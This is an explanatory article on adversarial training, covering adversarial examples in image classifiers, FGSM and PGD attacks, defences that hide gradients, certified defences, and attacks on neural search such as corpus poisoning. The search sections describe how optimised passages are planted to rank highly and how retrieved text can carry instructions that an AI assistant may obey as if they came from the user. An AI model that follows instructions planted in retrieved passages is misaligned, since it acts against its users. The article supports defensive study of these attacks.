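# Adversarial training: hardening models with strong attacks, from image classifiers to search and retrieval

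## Adversarial examples and attacks on search

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. An attack program alters the training inputs so that the current model gets them wrong, the model learns to answer correctly on the altered inputs, and the program then attacks the improved model. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers after finding that changes too small to see could make a good classifier mislabel almost any picture. Search engines have a related weakness. Many now use neural networks to rank pages for a query, and anyone who wants a page at the top has a reason to look for wording that those networks score too highly.

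### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier takes a picture, as a long list of pixel values x, and returns a label such as "panda". It computes a probability for each possible label and returns the most likely one. The probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers called weights, usually written θ. Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong the classifier is on a picture with the known label y. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

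The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each showing how fast the loss would rise or fall if one number, such as a weight or a pixel value, changed a little. Training computes the slopes for the weights and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses much the same calculation to find the slopes for the pixels. The sign of each slope shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would push the classifier towards a mistake.

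Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that very small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x, they searched for the smallest change r that would make a network give x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They found one for every image they tried, on every network. AlexNet, a well-known image network, labelled every photograph in a random selection "ostrich" after they were altered this way, although the altered versions were hard to tell from the originals. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still left about half correctly classified, while targeted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

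An adversarial example, then, is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Most definitions add that the alteration must be small or natural-looking, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) does, and "small" needs a precise meaning before anyone can defend against it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, supply one by fixing in advance the set of changes the attacker may make, the perturbation set. For images the common choice is every change δ that moves no pixel by more than ε:

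|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ball around x, though its shape is a cube. With ε = 8/255, a pixel at brightness 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and all the pixels can change at once. The ball roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. For instance, it leaves out a slight rotation, which no viewer would mind but which changes the brightness of many pixels by a large amount.

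*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such tiny changes matter using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. With ε = 0.01 and an average weight size of 0.1, the total shifts by 1 for an input of 1,000 pixels and by 100 for an input of 100,000 pixels. Each pixel moves by the same amount in both cases, but the larger input has more pixels whose effects add up. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out instead.

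Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that over short distances they come close. So they replaced the loss near x with a straight-line approximation and asked which change inside the ball raises it most. The answer is to move each pixel by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. If the slopes at three pixels are 0.3, −2.0 and 0.001, and ε is 0.01, the pixels change by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. Only the sign of each slope matters, because each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, and the attacker may as well use the full amount.

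The best-known demonstration alters a photograph of a panda so that it looks the same to people but the classifier labels it "gibbon" with high confidence. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, FGSM made one undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, though people can still read the digits easily. FGSM needs little computation because it takes only one step, but it can fail because the straight-line approximation may be poor by the end of that step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps, returning to the perturbation set after any step that leaves it.

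Both attacks are white-box, meaning that they need access to the model's weights, in this case to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or works on a substitute model, which helps because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. When Szegedy and colleagues tested examples built for one digit classifier on others, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers some protection but isn't reliable.

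### How a search system ranks

A search system starts from a collection of documents, or corpus, which it often cuts into passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. Running a large network over all of them for every query would take far too long, so systems commonly work in two stages. A fast retriever picks a small set of candidates, and a slower reranker ranks them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey of attacks and defences in search, treat the two stages as separate targets.

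Older retrievers such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the query, so they do badly on paraphrase. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage with the answer uses the word "villain". A dense retriever handles paraphrase better by comparing vectors instead of words. One network, the query encoder, turns the query into a list of numbers (768 in their system), and another, the passage encoder, does the same for each passage. The passage's score is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Since the passage vectors don't depend on the query, the system can compute them in advance and look up the best matches when a query arrives. On a set of real Google questions, their retriever found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions,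 compared with 59.1% for BM25.

Some dense retrievers use the cosine instead, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. An attacker can raise a passage's plain dot-product score by changing the length of its vector as well as its direction, but only direction affects the cosine.

The encoders learn from examples of queries with relevant and irrelevant passages, through what researchers call a contrastive loss. Write s⁺ for the score of the relevant passage and s₁, s₂ and so on for the scores of the irrelevant ones:

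loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …) ]

The fraction is near 1, and the loss near 0, when the relevant passage outscores all the others. If it scores 5 and two irrelevant passages score 3 and 1, the loss is 0.14. If the stronger irrelevant passage rises to 6, the loss rises to 1.32, and training will push that passage's score down and the relevant one's up. Irrelevant passages are easy to find, since the correct passage for one question in a training batch can serve as a wrong one for all the others. Karpukhin and colleagues added one harder irrelevant passage per question, which BM25 ranked highly but which lacked the answer. *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025) still starts from the same loss.

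The reranker takes the query and one candidate passage together, as a single text, and outputs a relevance score. This lets it compare the two word by word, which separate encoders cannot do, but it must run once for every pair. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) used BERT, a pretrained language model, to reorder the top 1,000 passages from BM25. An attacker gains nothing from a page that the reranker would score highly if the retriever never passes it on.

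### Scoring a ranking, and scoring an attack

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is a common measure of ranking quality. It is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. If the first relevant result is first for one query, second for another and fourth for a third, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. A variant, MRR@10, scores a query as zero if none of its top ten results is relevant. Nogueira and Cho's reranker raised MRR@10 from 0.167 to 0.365 on the development queries of MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries and passages.

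Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) accounts for degrees of relevance by giving each result a grade. It divides each grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. For example, if a query has two relevant pages, graded 3 and 2, in first and second place, the total is 3 + 2/1.585 = 4.26. This is the best possible order, so nDCG is 1. If an attacker puts a worthless page, graded 0, on top, the relevant pages move to second and third place, the total falls to 3/1.585 + 2/2 = 2.89, and nDCG drops to 0.68.

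Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which varies from study to study. In much of the work that Liu and colleagues survey, an attempt succeeds if the altered document rises in the ranking for its target query, even by one place. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the share of queries for which at least one planted passage appears in the top k results, with k set at 20 in the main tests. A rate of 60% could therefore mean that 60 of 100 altered documents rose or that 60 of 100 queries returned a planted passage, so the two figures are not comparable. Neither tracks MRR closely, since a planted passage in fifteenth place counts as a top-20 success but doesn't change MRR@10.

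### Who attacks search

Sellers have tried to manipulate search rankings since the early web. Search-engine optimisation includes both honest work on a page and "black-hat" tricks. The oldest of these tricks is term spamming, which means stuffing a page with the words people search for. Liu and colleagues consider term spamming a fading threat because it is easy to spot. They worry that neural rankers have made it possible to manipulate results with changes that a human reader would not notice.

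The trade has since moved on to AI assistants. The newspaper Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), described Chinese agencies that mass-produce reviews, invent medical experts and place the results where AI systems are likely to find them. A nonexistent smart wristband got onto AI recommendation lists this way. An industry representative told the paper that agencies prove they have delivered by asking the assistant the same question before and after the campaign and showing that the client's brand now appears.

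Those assistants rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them. This makes attacks on search more harmful in two ways. First, the answer blends its sources and doesn't label advertising, so it is harder for readers to see where each claim comes from and skip dubious sources than it is with a list of links. Second, a fetched passage can contain instructions, which the language model may follow as if the user had given them. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that searches a personal calendar, where an attacker would want such a passage to turn up for any question about meetings.

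Manipulating AI search results can take very little effort. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC journalist Thomas Germain recounts how he wrote a page on his own little-visited website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, though few other pages probably competed for that query. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports a wider test in which researchers planted material on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools picked up an invented concept within a week, but material on the other topics mostly failed to get through. Adding material on a topic the collection doesn't cover looks much easier than displacing existing pages, so the optimised attacks that researchers study are more useful to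 an attacker trying to displace pages.

### What an attacker of search can change

An attacker can alter the query, alter a document that is already in the collection, or add new documents.

Altering the query is the attack on search most similar to the panda example. In image search the query can be a picture, so the ε-ball applies unchanged, and a person might adjust a photograph before uploading it so that it no longer matches the original. Text queries offer fewer opportunities, because attackers seldom control what other people type.

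An attacker can alter an existing document, as when a seller edits a product page to raise its position for certain queries while keeping its meaning. The pixel ball has no direct equivalent here, because a word cannot be changed by 0.01. Researchers instead limit the attacker to, for instance, a fixed number of changed words or to synonyms. The attacker can still use the gradient to find the direction in which moving a word's vector would raise the score, and then try real words that lie in roughly that direction. Some attacks keep the visible text the same by swapping in characters that look identical on screen but have a different encoding.

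Adding documents to the collection is called corpus poisoning, and text that an attacker adds or optimises to rank higher than it deserves is called an adversarial passage. A new passage does not have to resemble an original, so the natural limit is on the number of passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif mention a budget of one for every 100,000 in the collection, or 88 for the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Their passages combine a message with a string of words optimised to make the passage rank highly for certain queries. In one example, the message is "Voldemort was right all along!" and the string, a jumble that includes "wizard", "Radcliffe" and "trilogy", makes the passage rank highly for questions about Harry Potter. The attacker does not need to know the exact questions, only a sample of the kind people ask. The attacker also does not need to break into anything, since strangers can add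 text to Wikipedia, Reddit and the open web.

Attackers can also get white-box access to the models behind many search services, because these services run retrievers whose weights anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of one small model by February 2025. Where the weights are private, an attacker can send the system many queries, collect the ranked lists it returns, train a substitute model to reproduce them, and attack the substitute. Each list contains a full ordering of documents, so it provides much more training information than a single label.

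Corpus poisoning leaves a model's weights unchanged, but it is easily confused with training-data poisoning, in which an attacker changes the weights by slipping bad examples into the material the model learns from. Readers discussed Germain's hot-dog page under a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but the page surfaced in answers within a day, so it almost certainly got there through live search. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a Chinese state research institute, drew the same distinction for Beijing Youth Daily, comparing the retrieval case to handing the model a doctored reference room. A corpus attack ends once someone finds and deletes the page, whereas a model trained on poisoned data stays affected until someone retrains or repairs it.

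## Why defenders train against the strongest attack they can build

Early defences against adversarial examples mostly answered one known attack at a time, which left them open to the next one. Mądry and colleagues instead defined what a robust classifier would have to guarantee, then looked for a training method that could deliver it. They argued that if a classifier's loss stays low even on the worst allowed change to each input, no allowed attack can fool it. Training can reduce that worst-case loss if it can find the worst change or one nearly as bad. PGD finds such changes about as well as any attack that relies on gradients, so a model trained to resist PGD should resist every attack of that kind. The first of their claims is true by definition, while the others rest mainly on experiments.

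### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each input before the classifier sees it:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the perturbation set, and E is the average over all the pictures x and labels y that the classifier might meet. The attacker solves the inner problem, which is to find the allowed change δ that raises the loss on one picture the most while the weights stay fixed. Training solves the outer problem, which is to find the weights that minimize the average of those worst losses. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.1 on a picture and 5 on its worst altered version, while another has 0.4 and 0.6. The first is better under the ordinary training objective, but the second is better under this "min-max" objective. Problems of this form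 go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) still treats this one as the standard way to train a robust network.

A low enough value would rule out every attack in the set, including ones nobody has invented yet. If the worst loss on a picture is below 0.69, the negative logarithm of one half, the true label keeps more than half of the probability after any allowed change, so the classifier still returns it. If the average worst loss is 0.07, at most about one picture in ten can have a worst loss of 0.69 or more, so robust accuracy is at least about 90%. But the average includes pictures the classifier has never seen, and training can only use a sample. The 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* still lists how much data robust training needs as an open question.

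The outer part is difficult too, because the worst δ for each picture changes whenever training changes the weights. Lowering the loss on the current worst input might therefore not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, resolves this for smooth losses with a single worst input, because the gradient of the loss at that input is then also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, and an attack finds the worst input only approximately. Even so, the loss on attacked inputs fell consistently when Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

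### How PGD searches for the worst change

The loss rises and falls many times across the perturbation set, and finding its exact maximum is very difficult, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes. Where FGSM settles for one full-sized step, PGD recomputes the gradient after each of its smaller ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps and α is the size of a step. Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For the pixel ball, this means returning every pixel that has changed too much to its nearest allowed value.

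Suppose a pixel may range from 92 to 108, and the search starts it at 105 and takes steps of 2. If the slope is positive twice in a row, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection resets to 108. By then the other pixels have also changed, so the slope at this one may have turned negative. If it has, the next step moves the pixel back to 106. FGSM would have moved the pixel straight to 108 or 92, depending on the slope at the original picture, and left it there.

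Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already published an FGSM with repeated steps in 2016. Mądry and colleagues started the search from random points inside the ball, so an attacker can repeat it on the same picture and keep the most damaging result.

### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Climbing a surface with many peaks normally doesn't guarantee that you end on a high one. To see how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues took five handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and five small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow cluster with no outliers, so a single run did about as well as the best of 100,000.

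The runs found different peaks. Their end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, in directions almost at right angles to one another. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some damaging changes pointed against the gradient at the original picture. FGSM cannot produce such changes, because it always moves with that gradient.

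From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no "first-order" attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher peaks than PGD does. They call PGD the universal first-order adversary. If they are right, a model that resists PGD also resists first-order attacks that nobody has written yet. They compare considering only first-order attacks to cryptography, where a standard definition of security considers only attackers with limited computing power.

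They also acknowledged that an isolated, much higher peak could exist where none of their runs went. Another weakness in the evidence is that every restart uses the same method. If the shape of the loss keeps PGD from finding a strong attack from one starting point, it may do so from all of them. The levelling-off of the loss is also weak evidence by itself. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD runs on small classifiers of clothing images and found that adversarially trained models with similar average loss curves had substantially different robust accuracies.

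Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, checked PGD against an attack that doesn't use the network's gradient. The attack nudges all the pixels at random and estimates a direction from the differences in loss. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under this attack and 47% under a gradient-based one. The gradient-free attack succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images.

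An exact check is possible for some networks. Many networks consist of simple units that are either on or off and behave linearly in each state. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) translated such networks into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. Given enough time, a solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists in the ball. On a small digit network trained against PGD, with ε at a tenth of the brightness range, PGD found errors on 9.03% of the test images, while the true error rate was 9.74%. The gap widened with larger perturbation sets. On another digit network, with ε at 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of the images, while the true rate was 48.98%. PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball.

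Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar check on a different many-step gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that works. On a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, the attack's changes were on average within about 12% of the smallest possible, but in many cases the smallest possible change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. The gradient had led the search away from the smallest change at the start, and random starting points did not help much. The restart experiment could not have revealed this kind of failure. So the conjecture looks roughly right for small networks and moderate ε, but becomes less reliable as the perturbation set grows.

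### Defences that hid their gradients

PGD needs useful gradients, or slopes, to find adversarial examples. A defence can make the gradients useless without removing those examples, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a classifier might first round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. A larger change can still push pixels over a rounding threshold and fool the classifier.

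In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, using only perturbations that each defence was supposed to withstand.

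They needed different techniques for different ways of hiding the gradient:

- Some defences put a step with no usable slope in front of the classifier, such as JPEG compression. The attack ran the real step when computing the classifier's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the slopes. For compression it was enough to pretend that the step left the picture unchanged.
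- Some defences added randomness, so that each gradient reflected one random draw. The attack averaged the gradient over many draws. One defence that randomly resized and padded its input had reported 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, and this reduced it to zero.
- Some defences ran a long computation to clean the picture first, which made the gradient shrink to nothing or blow up. Approximating the slopes took one of these, PixelDefend, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

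The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with ε at about 8 brightness levels out of 256, the best result on that data at that ε. The other defence, which generated its strongest training examples on a separate model, kept about 15% at half that ε, where standard adversarial training keeps over 70%. Although 47% is far from safe, most of the competing defences had fallen to single-digit accuracy.

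Several signs can reveal hidden gradients. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, and an attacker who sees the weights should beat one who doesn't. If either result is reversed, the stronger attack is probably following a misleading gradient. Two other warning signs are that random guessing finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, and that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the image without limit.

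Some defences had working gradients but seemed robust because nobody had used those gradients to attack them. Uesato and colleagues tested a network that cleaned images before classification and had won a competition at the NIPS conference. Its designers' white-box test had generated adversarial images against the classifier alone, then fed them to the defended model, which scored 75% in a rerun of that test. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy dropped to zero.

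### How a weak attack misleads training

A weak attack does more harm in training than in testing. Uesato and colleagues describe the problem with a simple subtraction. The loss that an attack finds equals the true worst-case loss minus a gap, which they call the model's obscurity to that attack:

measured loss = true worst-case loss − obscurity

Adversarial training minimizes the model's loss on the examples the attack finds. That loss can fall because the model has become more robust, or because the attack has become worse at finding examples that still fool the model, and the training objective doesn't favor the first over the second. The attack therefore has to stay strong throughout training, as the model learns to resist it.

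Training against FGSM can leave a network with no robustness to a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and it classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images correctly, but its accuracy under PGD was zero. It classified only 90.3% of unaltered images correctly, which is suspicious because an attack should lower accuracy. FGSM produces such a restricted set of changes that the network could learn to recognise them without becoming robust to any others. When ε is small, though, the loss is often close to linear within the ball, so FGSM comes close to PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

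Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences with hidden gradients, allows a more controlled comparison. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PGD can't take small steps through such codes, so the designers built a substitute attack, used it for adversarial training, and measured 80% accuracy under it. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then reduced accuracy to 30% with a better attack. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%, so the added defence had made the final model easier to fool. They attributed the difference to the weaker attack used in training.

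Carlini, Katz and colleagues showed that training one small digit network against PGD removed nearby adversarial examples instead of just making them harder to find. They compared it with a normally trained version on the 35 cases in which their solver finished for both. The smallest change that would fool the network averaged 0.039 of the brightness range after normal training and 0.165 after adversarial training, a factor of 4.2. The result is proven for those cases, so no future attack can overturn it, but it does not extend to larger networks or other images.

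### Lower bounds, upper bounds and certificates

For large networks in practical use, the evidence of robustness is usually that attacks have failed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing is little help in finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

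Any change that PGD finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since another change may be worse. Adversarial training therefore reduces a lower bound, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, which does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls too. Certified defences instead reduce an upper bound, which the worst-case loss cannot exceed.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, developed one such defence. The outputs that a network could produce as the attacker tries all the changes in the ball form a complicated shape that is hard to search. Wong and Kolter enclosed it in a larger, simpler shape by replacing each on-off unit with a few linear inequalities that the unit always satisfies. If no point in the larger shape would change the label, no allowed change to the picture can either. They also showed how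 to compute a valid bound with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training. Their digit classifier provably has an error rate below 5.8% under any attack with ε at 0.1.

Tjeng and colleagues used the exact solver on a digit network trained by Wong and Kolter's method with ε at 0.1 and found a true error of 4.38%. PGD found errors on 4.11% of the images, and the earlier certificate had guaranteed an error of at most 5.82%. PGD's figure was closer in this case, but of the two, only the certificate gave an upper bound on the error.

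Certification can make a network less accurate, because the enclosing shape includes outputs that no real picture could produce, and training has to guard against attacks that don't exist. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit networks with the same architecture. The certified one misclassified 1.89% of unaltered images, against 0.96% for the one trained with PGD. Accuracy fell much further on harder data. A certified CIFAR-10 network with ε at 8/255 classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly, with a proven robust accuracy of about 22%. The 47% accuracy that adversarial training kept under attack isn't proven, but a defender who wanted a usable classifier in 2018 had good reason to prefer it.

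### What the perturbation set leaves out

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem would protect only against the changes in S. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network with ε at 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks went slightly beyond that value. Training with a larger ε is not always possible. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to retrain the network with values up to 1.0, but the training did not succeed above 0.3. Above 0.5 the task is impossible, because the attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey.

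The ball also poorly describes what real attackers do. Someone disguising malicious software does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call the pixel ball a highly limited model of the threat, but defend its use because a classifier that fails even there will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. Robustness within the ball is therefore a necessary first step, but it is little evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. The choice of S matters even more for search. If S contains only synonym swaps, a ranker could resist all of them and still put a newly planted passage at the top.

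### Attacks for measuring and attacks for training

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as both the standard attack for testing defences and a common attack for training them. A test can use a slower attack than training can, because it runs once, on a finished model. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps per image, and saw no point in limiting the attacker's computation, since a model that takes ten times as long to fool is no more robust. A test can also combine many attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail, which is the idea behind AutoAttack.

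A good test should include an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that flagged statistically unlikely images, and it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. When they changed the attack to look for images that were both misclassified and statistically likely, the detector caught none. But an adaptive attack can still miss weaknesses that a better one would find. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen later defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks can't be automated, because each needs careful tuning to its target.

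That conclusion limits which attacks training can use, because a training attack has to run quickly and without supervision on every batch of examples, against weights that keep changing. Gradient-free search is orders of magnitude slower than PGD, so Uesato and colleagues consider adversarial training impractical for models without usable gradients. In retrieval, Ben-Tov and Sharif built their passage attack to measure the worst case, and mention defences only as another possible use.

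The strongest attack a defender can train with is usually weaker than the strongest one available for testing. A good score against the training attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the model has had thousands of chances to adapt to that attack. Defenders also have a reason to keep their models easy to attack with gradients. Hiding the gradient may stop an outsider for a while, but the defender then loses the quickest way to find the model's mistakes and train them away.

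## Projected-gradient adversarial training, step by step

Ordinary training works through the labelled pictures in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Mądry and colleagues' method adds one step, running a PGD attack on each batch just before adjusting the weights.

### The training loop

For a perturbation limit ε, a step size α and a number of attack steps K, each update runs as follows:

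1. Draw a batch of inputs with their labels, for example 128 pictures.
2. Start each input at a random point in its ball, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel.
3. Take K PGD steps of size α with the weights fixed, projecting each input back into its ball after every step.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked batch with respect to the weights, using the original labels, and move the weights against it.

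The program then discards the attacked pictures. It goes through the training set many times (200 in the original CIFAR-10 runs) and computes a new attack on each picture every time.

Step 4 treats the attacked picture as ordinary data, although the change δ depends on the weights, since the attack used them to find it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the usual implementation ignores this dependence and holds δ constant. Danskin's theorem, discussed below, justifies doing so.

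Some versions also train on clean images. Durgule gave equal weight to the losses on clean and attacked images, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images.

### One update by hand

A logistic classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through on paper. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the label times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

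This example uses weights (2, −1), input (0.5, 0.2), label +1 and ε = 0.3. The margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. The attacker may move the first input value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and the second from −0.1 to 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the attack starts from the input instead of a random point and takes two steps of size 0.2.

The loss rises when the first number falls or the second rises, so the first step moves to (0.3, 0.4), where the margin is 0.2. The second step moves to (0.1, 0.6). Both numbers are now out of range, and the projection brings them back to (0.2, 0.5). The margin there is −0.1, so the classifier now gives the wrong answer, and the loss is 0.74.

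Next comes the weight update. For this loss, a gradient step adds the input to the weights (for label +1), multiplied by the learning rate and by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. At the attacked point that probability is 0.525. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are

(2 + 0.525 × 0.2, −1 + 0.525 × 0.5) ≈ (2.105, −0.738)

and the margin at (0.2, 0.5) rises to about +0.05. In a linear classifier the worst point depends only on the signs of the weights, which have not changed, so +0.05 is also the new worst-case margin. No allowed change to this input can fool the classifier any more.

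An ordinary update on the clean point would have given weights of about (2.155, −0.938) and a worst-case margin of −0.04, so an attacker could still cause a misclassification. The two updates differ in how far an attacker can then lower the margin. This reduction is at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which was 0.90 at the start. The clean update raises the margin on the unaltered input to 0.89, but it also raises the maximum reduction to 0.93. The update on the attacked point raises the margin to 0.90 and cuts the maximum reduction to 0.85, mostly by shrinking the second weight, which had only been lowering the margin on this input and accounted for a third of the original maximum reduction.

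A linear classifier makes the attack easy. The slopes keep their signs everywhere, so FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step.

### Why the gradient at the worst point is the right one

Training should lower the worst-case loss, φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y), but the algorithm only computes the gradient of the loss at one attacked input. Danskin's theorem equates the two gradients, even though the worst input may shift as the weights move. The current δ is already the best the attacker can do, so adjusting it slightly gains almost nothing. With δ* as the worst change,

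∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The theorem requires a closed and bounded perturbation set, which the pixel ball is, and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights varies continuously. This formula also requires a single worst change. The logistic example meets all three conditions. A neural network trained with PGD can violate the last two, and PGD may also fail to find δ*.

The lack of smoothness is the least serious of these. Networks built from on-off units have kinks where a unit switches. Mądry and colleagues point out that these kinks take up no volume, so training should practically never land on one.

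PGD's failure to find the true maximum matters more. Mądry and colleagues argue that the point it finds is at least the worst in some smaller region, and that the theorem holds if the attacker must stay in that region. The update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but the loss at a worse point elsewhere in the ball could still rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, and relies instead on adversarial training working well in practice.

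If several changes tie for worst, moving against the gradient at any one of them does not always lower the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that it does. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss no matter how small the learning rate is.

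An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose two changes tie for worst, and the gradients of the loss are (1, 2) at the first and (1, −1) at the second. Moving the weights by a small amount t against the first gradient lowers the first loss by about 5t but raises the second by about t. The second change is now the worst, so the worst-case loss has risen. Moving along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and concluded that it must fall when they move the other way. That would follow for a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can have kinks, and at a kink it can rise in both directions.

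Near-ties are probably common, even if exact ties are rare, because PGD restarts on the same image typically reach many separate local maxima with similar loss. With a weight update of practical size, near-ties can cause the same problem as exact ones. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) makes this point about text classifiers, where a step that protects a model against one altered sentence can leave it weaker against others.

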